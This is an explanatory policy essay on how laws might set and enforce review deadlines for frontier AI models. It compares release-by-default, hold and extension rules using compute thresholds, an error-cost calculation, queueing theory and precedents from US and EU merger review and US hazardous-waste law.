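# Review deadlines for frontier AI models and what happens when the regulator misses them

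## What a review deadline is and what can happen when it passes

A review deadline is a date by which a government agency must finish examining something a company wants to do, such as buy a rival or sell a new drug. Some proposals would set one for reviews of the most capable AI models. Deadlines give lawmakers a way to control agencies. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, group control over the timing of agency action with better-studied tools such as appointments and funding. Agencies often miss deadlines, so every law that sets one also determines, sometimes by accident, what the company may do when that happens.

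### An invented case

Suppose a country's law covers every AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer finishes a model at 3 × 10²⁶ and wants to sell access to it. The count alone makes it a *flagged model*, meaning one that must be reviewed because it meets a screening test. The developer files its documents on 1 March, and the agency has 60 days to evaluate the model. By mid-April, its staff have measured how well the model breaks into computer networks. The tests on biological weapons need outside specialists, who start late, and half of those tests are still unfinished on 30 April, day 60. Nobody has found anything alarming, but the agency can't yet say whether the model is safe.

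A law of this kind sets up a *screen-then-evaluate* regime, in which a quick test selects models for a slower expert evaluation that determines what happens next. In the United States, the obvious evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*CAISI*), a Commerce Department body that already tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from OpenAI, one of those developers, would make such evaluations compulsory for the most capable models.

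The *review clock* is the 60 days together with the rules for starting, pausing and extending them. An agency may have a *stop-the-clock power*, which lets it pause the clock, usually when the applicant's information is incomplete. If this agency had paused the clock on day 20 to ask for missing test records, and the developer had taken 14 days to supply them, the deadline would have moved from 30 April to 14 May.

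During the review period, the developer may not sell access, a ban called a *standstill*. A separate rule determines what happens on 1 May if the agency has not decided. Under *release by default*, the developer may go ahead. *Tacit approval* is a form of release by default in which the law treats the agency's silence as formal approval, giving the developer the same permission as one whose model passed every test. Under *hold by default*, the developer must wait until the agency decides, however long that takes. Under a *lapsing hold*, the developer must wait only until a fixed date, such as 30 May, unless an official or a court renews the hold.

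### Why compute can flag a model but not judge it

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

Training compute makes a good screen because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's architecture and the quantity of data, and can calculate it before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, if the training method is the same. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out small firms and university labs.

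A model's danger is much harder to judge from its compute, which Heim and Koessler call a "very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each were 0.8, and nothing else tied compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. (These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured the correlation between capabilities and risk.) Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

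Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". They argue that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, like notifying the regulator or running an evaluation, while heavier and more final duties should wait for a better measure. Rules in other fields work this way. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler do allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if the evaluation shows they were unnecessary.

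Even using compute thresholds as a filter is disputed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that Sara Hooker rejects them as poor proxies for risk, while others would use them only in combination with closer measures. Technical change has strengthened the sceptics' case. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, a later form of training, and the compute a model uses while answering have both since grown in relative importance. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it surveys attaches a duty to the compute used while answering.

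A model can now fall below the compute threshold more easily than in 2024. *Beyond Training* still treats the threshold as a useful pre-screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion, that if governments use compute thresholds at all, they may work best as an easily applied first filter. These criticisms weaken the case for using compute to screen models, and they weaken the case for using it as the final judgment even more.

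The two most important thresholds at present are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The presumption brings extra duties, but the developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations plus a company-size test of over $500 million a year in AI revenue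 or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models increases tenfold in roughly 20 months. In July 2024, they knew of no official report of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By October 2025, outside analysts estimated that a few models were above that level, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If the trend continues, a fixed threshold will cover more models each year, and the agency will have more evaluations to finish in the same number of days.

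Some proposals use compute alone to decide whether a training run is allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. All four would ban training runs above a strict limit, which falls somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. These bans don't depend on an evaluation, so there is no review deadline for the regulator to miss.

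In a screen-then-evaluate regime, if the evaluation is unfinished when the deadline arrives on day 60, the agency has only the compute count and the results of whatever tests its staff have completed. Continuing to hold the model extends a precaution based largely on the compute count. Releasing the model has the same practical effect as if it had passed the evaluation.

### Standstill, clock and default

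"A 60-day review" could describe several quite different laws. Review laws differ in whether the developer must wait, how long the agency has, and what happens if the agency runs out of time. The table shows how freely these choices can be combined.

| What the law provides | Standstill? | Clock | Position on day 61 if the agency has not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release without approval; no deadline | Yes | None | Developer waits |
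| No release without approval; decision due in 60 days | Yes | 60 days | Developer waits |
| Notify the agency, then wait 60 days | Yes | 60 days | Developer may release |
| Agency must evaluate within 60 days; release allowed at any time | No | 60 days | Model may already be on sale |
| Publish a safety report at or before release | No | None | No review is pending |

California's law belongs in the bottom row because a developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment but doesn't need permission to deploy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

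Arguments about review often focus on the length of the deadline when other rules can matter more. A 60-day deadline with hold by default can keep a model off the market for a year, while a 180-day deadline with release by default ends the wait on day 180, unless the agency can pause or extend it. Cutting the deadline from 180 days to 60 therefore may not prevent a long delay. Similarly, a long deadline may not keep a dangerous model off the market during review. If the law has no standstill barring release during that time, evaluators may spend six months studying a product already in use.

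The standstill also has a scope, which might cover only public sale or include the developer's own internal use. SB 53 imposes no standstill, but lawmakers writing one could borrow its definition of deployment, which excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI's proposal would likewise let developers share a model with trusted testers before or during CAISI's review.

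### When the law names no consequence

Legislators sometimes set a deadline without saying what happens if an agency misses it. American federal law is fairly settled on the result. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that when a statute specifies no consequence for lateness, federal courts will not ordinarily invent one. The Court relied on an earlier case, *Brock v. Pierce County*, in which the Secretary of Labor had 120 days to rule on a complaint about misuse of federal grant money and took longer. His late ruling was valid because the deadline was meant to spur him to act, not to end his authority when it passed.

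A missed deadline of this sort changes nobody's legal position. The agency can still act, and the developer has the same freedom it had the day before. The rest of the statute determines how much freedom that is. One law might read: "Nobody may release a flagged model without the agency's approval. The agency shall decide within 60 days." On 1 May the developer in the invented case has no approval, so the ban still applies. The law creates a hold by default, though it doesn't use that term. Another law with the same deadline might read only: "The agency shall evaluate each flagged model within 60 days of notice." That law never barred the developer from releasing the model, and it still doesn't on 1 May.

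Small differences in a law's wording can determine whether a developer may release a model when the regulator misses its deadline. A ban on release "for 60 days after notice" ends automatically, but only the agency can end a ban that lasts "until the agency completes its evaluation." The second ban therefore works as an approval requirement, even though it doesn't mention approval, and the developer must keep waiting if the agency misses its deadline.

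The deadline still has some value to a developer whose review has stalled. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how agencies work, requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time" even where Congress sets no date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Courts can order an agency to act when it delays unreasonably. Such claims are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching materials. A developer who wins gets a decision, but it can be a refusal. These rules apply in the US, and elsewhere a general statute may treat an agency's silence as a decision.

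### What can follow a missed deadline

A legislature that chooses a consequence for a missed deadline has five broad options, which it can combine. Their merits depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how long the agency's queue is.

*Release* is the option OpenAI proposes. Developers could deploy "without penalty" if a lack of staff, hardware or anything else kept CAISI from finishing in time. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would only evaluate models and recommend safeguards, so a missed deadline would not amount to tacit approval. A law could still let the agency finish its review on day 90 and act on what it finds, though the model would already have users by then.

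A *hold* prevents a model's release while evaluators work. It can be open-ended, or the law can make it expire. Anthropic's framework contains a restriction that expires, but it applies when a catastrophic risk is imminent. An agency could then impose provisional remedies, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. If the same rule applied to late reviews, the agency would have to justify the hold to someone outside the agency or lose it.

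An *extension* gives the agency more days. The law may grant them automatically, or only if the agency gives reasons or the developer agrees. In the invented case, another 30 days might well be enough to complete the biological tests. If the tests are still unfinished on day 90, the review is overdue again, as it was on day 60, so the law also needs to specify what happens then.

*Limited release* allows the developer to release the model under conditions. The developer might serve only a few hundred vetted customers, or block requests about biology because the biology tests are unfinished. It might also have to keep the model on its own servers and withhold the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Withholding the weights affects what the agency can do later, because a developer can shut off access to a server in an afternoon but cannot recall weights that thousands of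 people have downloaded.

Finally, the law can *transfer the decision* to a minister, a court or an outside evaluator. The new decision-maker may have more authority or a smaller backlog than the agency, but will start with the same unfinished tests. It can also run out of time, so however many extensions and transfers a statute provides, the last one must end in some form of release or in a hold.

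## Theory: when releasing by default costs more than holding

If the regulator misses its deadline, releasing the model may put a dangerous product on sale, while holding it may keep a safe one from people who would benefit. A short calculation shows when the first mistake does more harm than the second, though its inputs are hard to estimate.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Take the developer in the invented case on 1 May, with half of the biological tests unfinished. The comparison needs five quantities:

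- *p*, the chance that the model is dangerous, given everything the agency knows that day
- *H*, the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody ever withdrew it
- *u*, the share of that harm that a later recall cannot prevent
- *c*, the cost to society of each day's delay to a safe model
- *T*, the number of extra days the agency needs

Assume first that a finished review would catch any danger. If the model is dangerous, a hold prevents all of the harm, whereas release followed by a recall on day T lets through the share u. Release therefore has an expected cost of p·u·H. If the model is safe, the hold costs c for each of T days, which gives an expected cost of (1 − p)·c·T. Release costs more than holding when

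p·u·H > (1 − p)·c·T

Solving for p gives a break-even chance of danger, c·T / (u·H + c·T). Above that figure, holding is cheaper.

Suppose a day's delay costs $20 million, the agency needs 60 more days, and a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm. (All three figures are invented.) Holding a safe model then costs $1.2 billion. If a recall would prevent none of the harm, so that u = 1, the break-even chance of danger is 1.2/101.2, or about 1.2 percent. If a recall would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, so that u = 0.1, the break-even chance is about 10.7 percent. An agency that puts the chance of danger at 5 percent should hold the model in the first case and release it in the second.

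Much therefore depends on u, which is close to 1 if the developer publishes the weights. It can be far lower if the model runs only on the developer's servers and the agency keeps reviewing it after release. If staff end the review once the model is on sale, nobody discovers the danger on day 60 and there is no recall. The share u also grows with T, because misusers have more time to act before the recall.

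Real evaluations miss some dangerous models. If the finished review would catch only half of them, the other half will go on sale on day 60 anyway, so the hold prevents half as much expected harm. The left side of the inequality becomes 0.5·p·u·H, and the break-even chance rises to about 2.3 percent when u = 1 and 19.4 percent when u = 0.1. A review that could never detect danger would never justify a hold, however dangerous the model. Reviews can also wrongly fail models that are safe, but that error doesn't affect the comparison if the agency would finish its review and act on the result under either rule.

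The value of p depends on the results of the tests the agency has already completed. Suppose that 4 percent of models like this one are dangerous, and that half of the dangerous ones would have failed the tests completed by day 60. If the model passes those tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 percent. With the figures above, and if the remaining tests would catch every remaining danger, that chance is still high enough to justify holding a model with downloadable weights, but far too low to justify holding one that the developer can withdraw.

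Nobody has good estimates of p or H for frontier models, which is the most serious objection to the exercise. The formula is still useful for working out how bad the harm would need to be to justify a delay. If an official thinks the chance of danger is one in a thousand, and u = 1, a 60-day delay is justified when the harm would be at least about $1.2 trillion. The formula also counts a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, so people who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe should hold at a lower p.

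The daily cost c is easy to overstate. If customers can keep using last year's model in the meantime, society loses only the difference in value between the two models, though a developer might well cite revenue of $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. However, if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, holding this one prevents little harm, while its developer loses customers every day.

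### Why T depends on the queue

An agency may need more time because a model is hard to test or because other models are ahead of it. The standard M/M/1 queueing model separates these two causes. It assumes that AI models arrive at random and that a single team reviews them in order of arrival, with each review taking a random length of time. (The two Ms stand for "memoryless", meaning that how long ago the last model arrived, or how long a review has already taken, does not help predict what happens next.) If λ models arrive each year and the team can review μ, with μ larger than λ, the share of models whose reviews are still unfinished t years after filing is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

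Suppose a team can complete 12 reviews a year, or one a month on average, and the deadline is 90 days, or about a quarter of a year. If 10 models arrive a year, e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, of reviews are unfinished at the deadline. If 6 arrive, about 22 percent are. If no model had to wait for its review to start, only about 5 percent would run past 90 days, so most of the lateness comes from waiting. An agency with enough staff to review every model in an average year can therefore miss most of its deadlines.

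If 10 models arrive for review each year, the regulator would need capacity for about 22 a year to keep late reviews down to 5 percent. The review team would be idle more than half the time, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

The queue also determines how much longer a late AI model will wait. Because the queueing model is memoryless, a review that has missed its deadline has as long left, on average, as one that has just begun. That average is two months with 6 arrivals a year and six months with 10. Six months of delay at $20 million a day costs $3.65 billion, and the break-even chances rise accordingly.

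| Extra time needed | Dangers the review catches | Break-even p if u = 1 | Break-even p if u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | All | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| 60 days | Half | 2.3% | 19.4% |
| Six months | All | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| Six months | Half | 6.8% | 42.2% |

Further down the table, the case for releasing the model is stronger because the agency is slower or its tests are worse, not because the model is safer.

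Several of the queueing model's assumptions are wrong for AI, and some make the estimated waits too short while others make them too long. Rival developers tend to release AI models close together, which makes queues longer than random arrivals would. Reviews probably vary less in length than assumed. If every review took exactly a month, the average time from filing to decision with 10 arrivals a year would fall from six months to three and a half, which is still longer than the deadline. An agency can also run reviews in parallel, review the most worrying AI model first, or work faster as a deadline approaches, an effect researchers have measured in drug reviews.

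The calculation also assumes that arrivals are stable and that every model stays in the queue. Under a fixed compute threshold, arrivals may rise every year, and if they reach 12 the queue grows without limit. Under release by default, an agency might abandon overdue reviews, which would shorten the queue for other models but leave the abandoned ones on sale with nobody testing them.

### What each rule rewards

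The analysis so far assumes that the agency's speed is fixed, but officials, developers and legislators all respond to the rule they work under. Gersen and O'Connell, in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, describe the basic relationship as one between a principal (Congress), an agent (the agency) and a monitor (the courts). Congress usually knows less than the agency about the right decision, so it struggles to dictate the content of decisions and can more easily dictate when they are due.

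The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to choose a sensible date. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies regularly miss the deadlines Congress sets for new regulations. Gersen and O'Connell find that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. A deadline also draws staff away from work without one, and it can lower the quality of decisions by rushing them. At an AI agency, the work without a deadline would probably include monitoring models already on sale. If staff leave that work to finish reviews on time, recalls come later and u rises for every model already released.

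Release by default gives a developer a reason to delay the review. The developer can answer questions slowly, send the staff too many documents to read in time, or submit three models in the agency's busiest month. The usual remedy is to start the clock only when the file is complete and pause it while the developer owes an answer. That works, but an agency that wants more time can then keep asking questions, and a broad power to pause the clock turns release by default into a hold. A better protection may be that developers must return to the same officials with new models every few months.

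Legislators can also exploit the rule by cutting the agency's budget. More reviews then run late and more models go on sale without a finished evaluation, although nobody has voted to weaken the law. Developers have little reason to complain, whereas under hold by default the same cut would delay their products and they would have good reason to lobby for more reviewers.

That reply has a limit. Underfunding a review favours developers when the default is release, but opponents of a technology can use it in the same way when the default is a hold. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* gives the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. Congress set a three-year deadline for the licensing decision and then failed to fund the review. The repository could not open without a licence, so the lack of funding had the same effect as a refusal.

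Holding by default also gives the agency a reason to delay. If it refuses a model, it must give reasons, which the developer can challenge in court, but it can keep the model off the market without giving any reasons by not deciding. Officials may also expect more blame for a disaster they permitted than for a useful product that arrived late. White House review of draft regulations is a similar hold, because an agency can't issue its regulation until the review ends. The review has a limit of 120 days, but it held up food-safety rules for a year (Farber and O'Connell 2014).

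The developer's remedy is to ask a court to order a decision. Where a statute sets no deadline, most American courts weigh the length of the delay, the interests it harms, the agency's other priorities and any bad faith, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a court order doesn't add evaluators, so if the delay comes from a queue, moving one developer to the front pushes the others back.

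### Who pays for the evidence

The error-cost formula takes the agency's evidence as given, but someone has to produce it, and whoever pays for the tests decides when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this as a game between a company and an evaluator. The company pays for research day by day, and both sides see the results, which are very noisy but drift upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. The company gains the same amount from approval either way, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

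An evaluator who has to decide immediately approves a product once the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. If the harm from approving a bad product is nine times the benefit of approving a good one, the evaluator needs to be at least 90 percent sure that the product is good. This is the same error-cost comparison as before, except that the company can now decide how much evidence to pay for.

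Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. When the company can apply only once and the evaluator must answer yes or no, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. When the evaluator can send the company back for more tests, it demands stronger evidence, because the company pays for the tests. The company then gives up sooner on products with poor early results, including some good ones. When the evaluator can commit to a standard in advance, it sets a lower bar than it would without that commitment, so that the company keeps testing. Both sides are better off than when the evaluator can keep asking for more tests.

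If research were free and nobody minded waiting, the advance standard would produce no errors, while the single application would let through too many harmful products. Realistic costs largely reverse that ranking. An evaluator who ignores the company's gains from approval sets too strict a standard, so companies abandon too many good products. When research or delay is expensive enough, society does better under the single application.

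This gives some formal support to the complaint that regulators with unlimited time ask for too much, but much less to release by default. Even under the arrangement that favours the company most, the evaluator looks at the evidence and can refuse, and silence never counts as approval. The game also has no queue, and the company pays for all the research, whereas an AI agency would run many of its own tests. Approval in the game is irreversible (u = 1). A later paper, *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), covers withdrawal after approval and legal liability.

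The result about advance standards is probably the most useful one for AI. If an agency published the standards a model must meet before developers began testing, developers would have a reason to produce the evidence before the review period started.

### Penalty defaults

A default can also draw information out of the party that has it. The contract law scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed this idea in 1989. Courts fill gaps in contracts with default terms, and some of these are terms that one party would dislike rather than terms most people would have agreed to. That gives the party a reason to speak up and negotiate something else. Ayres and Gertner called such terms *penalty defaults*.

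Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when the replacement for his broken crankshaft arrived late. The court refused because the shipper had not known how much depended on the delivery. Under that rule, a customer who could suffer unusually large losses must disclose this in advance or bear those losses himself.

Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) applies the idea to regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a company can escape by proposing an acceptable alternative. To get the alternative approved, the company has to disclose what it knows, and it may have to find out things that nobody knew. The paper's main example is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure. Businesses must warn anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen unless they can show that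 the risk is insignificant, which is difficult and expensive. A state agency can set a numerical level of exposure that counts as safe, so polluters have an unusual reason to help their regulator write standards. California has set nearly 300 of them.

Holding by default can work as a penalty default for AI developers. A developer knows far more than the agency about how it trained its model and what its own tests found. If uncertainty keeps the model off the market, the developer gains by resolving it. Under release by default, the model can go out even if uncertainty remains at the deadline, so the developer has a reason to withhold unfavorable test results. The argument is weaker when the developer can't supply the missing information, as in the invented case where the outside biologists started late, because a hold then penalizes the developer without producing any information.

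Harsh defaults also encourage people to avoid the rule. US federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen writes that agencies redesign projects to stay below the "significant" threshold because the process is so costly. That often helps the environment, but usually nobody checks afterwards whether the promised protections worked. A developer that would face an open-ended hold once training reached 10²⁶ operations has a similar reason to stop just short.

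### Hammers, and the hazardous-waste ban of 1984

A *hammer* is a penalty default with a deadline. If the agency has not acted by then, a strict rule written by the legislature takes effect. The best-known example comes from American hazardous-waste law. By 1984, Congress had lost patience with how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was writing disposal standards, so it amended the law to ban land disposal of hazardous waste, category by category, on fixed dates. Waste that met an EPA treatment standard would be exempt from the ban. If the EPA had not written the standard by the deadline, companies would, with few exceptions, have no legal way to bury the waste.

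The threat of a ban changed how both the waste companies and EPA behaved. The companies had reason to give EPA the data it needed and not to obstruct its work. EPA issued its standards for solvents and dioxins on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban on those wastes began. Karkkainen writes that the agency finished on time for every category of waste under the ban, after a decade of doing very little.

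Congress wanted a frightening default, but it also provided ways to avoid shutting down large parts of industry. In July 1987, the statutory ban took effect for liquid wastes with high concentrations of cyanide or certain metals. In August 1988, EPA had to deal with the first third of a long list of remaining wastes, but its *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) set standards for only some of them. Under what officials called the "soft hammer", companies could keep putting the others in landfills and ponds if the site had double liners and groundwater monitoring, or equivalent protection, and the company certified that it had no practical alternative. The full ban would apply on 8 May 1990 to any waste still without a standard. EPA could also postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity.

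In the same law, Congress set a six-month deadline for wastes that EPA identified as hazardous after 1984, but attached no ban. EPA missed those deadlines, as its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* acknowledges. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and EPA agreed to a new timetable under a court order. It issued the resulting rules in four phases between 1991 and 1998. Under one statute, EPA thus largely met the deadlines backed by a ban and missed those without one. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the threat of a ban may have worked partly by pulling staff away from the newer wastes, a side effect Gersen and O'Connell warn about.

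Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that hammers now also matter because they discourage lawsuits. An industry loses nothing by suing to overturn an agency's rule if no rule would replace it, but suing is risky if a strict statute would apply instead. Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Its strict mortgage standards were due to take effect automatically if the new consumer finance agency issued no rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied large amounts of data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit-card fees, Congress told the Federal Reserve to write a cap but gave no figure to apply in the meantime. Merchants sued over the Fed's 2011 cap, lost, and sued again in another court, and in 2025 a court struck the cap down. An appeal is pending.

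Two cases chosen by an advocate of hammers can't show how much of the difference was due to the hammer. Mortgage lenders, for example, had just caused a financial crisis and were in a weak position to resist. Still, the point about incentives carries over to AI reviews. If models are released by default, a developer that ties up the agency in court may reach the deadline with its model untested, whereas if models are held by default, a lawsuit that slows the review only makes the developer wait longer.

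It is less clear that a hold would hurry the agency, because a default speeds up an agency only if its officials dislike the result. The land ban put pressure on EPA because it would have disrupted much of American industry, and officials would have been held responsible. A hold on one AI model would mainly affect one developer and its customers, and a cautious agency may not mind that. Karkkainen argues that when a law grants a permit after the agency misses its deadline, officials may likewise be content to let the deadline pass and save themselves the work.

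## Merger control in practice: waiting periods, second-stage reviews and the filing surge of 2021

Competition agencies have run screen-then-evaluate regimes since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must report it and wait while officials study whether it would harm competition. The screen is mostly deal size, a crude guide to competitive harm, much as compute is a crude guide to danger. In both the United States and the European Union, a deal may go ahead if officials miss the deadline, but only the American agencies can still challenge it afterwards. American filings more than doubled in 2021, so the record also covers a period when the agencies couldn't keep up.

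### A filing in the United States

The American procedure comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, companies could merge without telling the government, which had to sue afterwards to break them up. Buyer and seller must now report most deals above a threshold ($126.4 million from February 2025) to both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), according to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies agree which of them will investigate.

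Once both companies have filed, they must wait 30 days before closing the deal, or 15 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. Closing the deal or running the other business before the wait is over can bring a fine of up to $53,088 a day. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily operations too soon.

If the deal is plainly harmless, the agencies can grant *early termination*, which ends the wait before day 30. If they do nothing, the companies may close the deal when the 30 days are up. If the agencies want to know more, they must issue a *second request*, a demand for documents and data, before then.

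When agency staff are close to a decision but need more time, the buyer can restart the 30-day waiting period once, without paying a new fee, by withdrawing its filing and refiling within two business days. Buyers do this because waiting another month usually costs less than complying with a second request. Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Regarding the Announcement of Pre-Consummation Warning Letters* (2021) that a full investigation can require several terabytes of documents and cost millions of dollars.

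A second request extends the standstill until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied with it (10 days for cash tender offers). Under the U.S. Code, only a federal court can extend the wait further, and only if a company has failed to hand over the required information. If the companies think a request is too burdensome, or disagree with staff about whether they have complied, a senior official from outside the case hears the dispute.

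Suppose two companies file on 1 March, so the 30-day waiting period ends on 31 March. They withdraw that day and refile on 2 April, which gives the agency until 2 May. On 2 May it issues a second request, which the companies need four months to answer. They comply on 2 September and, ignoring weekends, may close after 2 October, seven months after they first filed. The agency's waiting periods account for only about 90 of those days, and the companies spend most of the rest collecting documents.

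In practice, investigations take longer. Second-request investigations whose outcomes the agencies announced in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months, according to the law firm Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026). Most investigations end without an announcement, so that average may overrepresent harder cases. Reviews became shorter in 2026, according to a later update (Akin, 2026).

Much of the extra time comes from *timing agreements*, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the law requires before closing. They sign because an agency that feels rushed can sue on the evidence it already has, and a few more weeks give the companies a chance to change the agency's mind or negotiate a settlement. But timing agreements can run out too. In May 2021, 7-Eleven bought the Speedway chain of filling stations from Marathon Petroleum after extending its agreement with the FTC several times.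 Wilson wrote that every commissioner had reason to believe the deal was illegal, yet the FTC had not ordered 7-Eleven to sell anything. In June, 7-Eleven settled by agreeing to sell nearly 300 stations.

When the waiting period ends, the companies may close the deal by default, but the agency's silence does not count as approval. Under the statute, an agency's failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding" against the deal later. The FTC's *Adjusting Merger Review to Deal with the Surge in Merger Filings* (2021) likewise states that leaving a deal unchallenged is not an "approval" or "clearance".

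If either agency finds a problem with a deal, it has to persuade a judge to stop it. In cases the FTC brought in 2025, one court stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves, while another ruled against the FTC over a merger of two makers of medical-device coatings. The American standstill is therefore close to a lapsing hold. The agency can extend it once by asking for more information, and after that it needs a court order.

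### The European procedure

In the EU, the European Commission both investigates large mergers and decides whether to allow them, without going to court. The rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation. Under the standstill in Article 7, companies may not complete a deal until the Commission has cleared it or the law treats it as cleared. The standstill has two exceptions, both similar to the limited release described earlier for AI models. A company making a public takeover bid may buy the shares if it notifies the Commission promptly and doesn't use their voting rights. The Commission can also waive the standstill for a particular deal and impose conditions.

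The first phase lasts 25 working days, or about five weeks. It grows to 35 if the companies offer remedies, such as selling a factory, or if a member state asks to handle the case itself. The Commission must then clear the deal or open a second phase, which lasts 90 working days. If the companies offer remedies on or after the 55th working day of the second phase, the Commission gets another 15. The companies can also request or agree to extensions totalling up to 20 working days. With every extension, the two phases last 160 working days, or about 32 weeks. The legal database Better Regulation lists the article that sets these limits as applicable, with no known changes since 1 May 2004 (*Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004)).

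| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 |
| Second stage | 30 days after the companies comply with the second request | 90 working days, up to 125 |
| Time spent waiting for information | Doesn't count during the second stage | Doesn't count if the Commission formally suspends the clock |
| Who can block the deal | A court | The Commission |
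| If the agency has not acted by the deadline | Companies may close; the agency can still sue | The law treats the deal as cleared |

The last row reflects Article 10(6), which deems a merger compatible with the common market if the Commission misses either deadline. The Commission makes the same finding when it clears a deal, so a missed deadline amounts to tacit approval. This is a heavy penalty because the Commission loses its chance to prohibit the merger.

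The Commission can suspend the deadline only "exceptionally", when a company's conduct has forced the Commission to demand information or order an inspection by formal decision. It gains much more time before the clock starts. The 25 days begin only after the Commission has received complete information, and it can reject a filing as incomplete. Companies therefore send drafts and answer questions beforehand, in what lawyers call *pre-notification*. In difficult cases these talks go on for months, and the regulation sets no limit on them.

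Officials who face tacit approval can be expected to respond this way. The companies cannot close the merger while they negotiate over the draft filing, so the standstill already applies, and nobody has missed a deadline. An AI law with a 60-day clock that starts on "complete" documentation would lead to the same talks, and the time spent on them would not appear in a published count of days from filing to decision. One remedy is a rule that treats a filing as complete unless the agency lists what is missing within, say, ten days.

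### How many deals reach the second stage

In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, companies reported 2,006 transactions to the American agencies. The agencies could issue a second request in 1,944 of them. Of those, they opened an initial investigation of 189, or 9.7 percent, and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1 percent. Over the ten years from 2016, the share receiving a second request ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. In the EU, roughly 3 percent of deals notified since 1990 have reached a second phase, according to the Commission's running statistics.

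The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, two of which fell outside the reporting rules. Only five led to a contested lawsuit, and in the other 13 the companies settled, changed the deal or gave it up.

The American figures also show that a size threshold does little by itself. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, four received a second request, whereas none of the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million did. Size therefore helps identify deals that need investigation, but 37 of the 41 second requests concerned deals worth less than $10 billion. A threshold at that level would have missed nine-tenths of the deals that staff thought worth a full investigation. The American system sets its threshold low and relies on staff to clear the harmless deals within a month.

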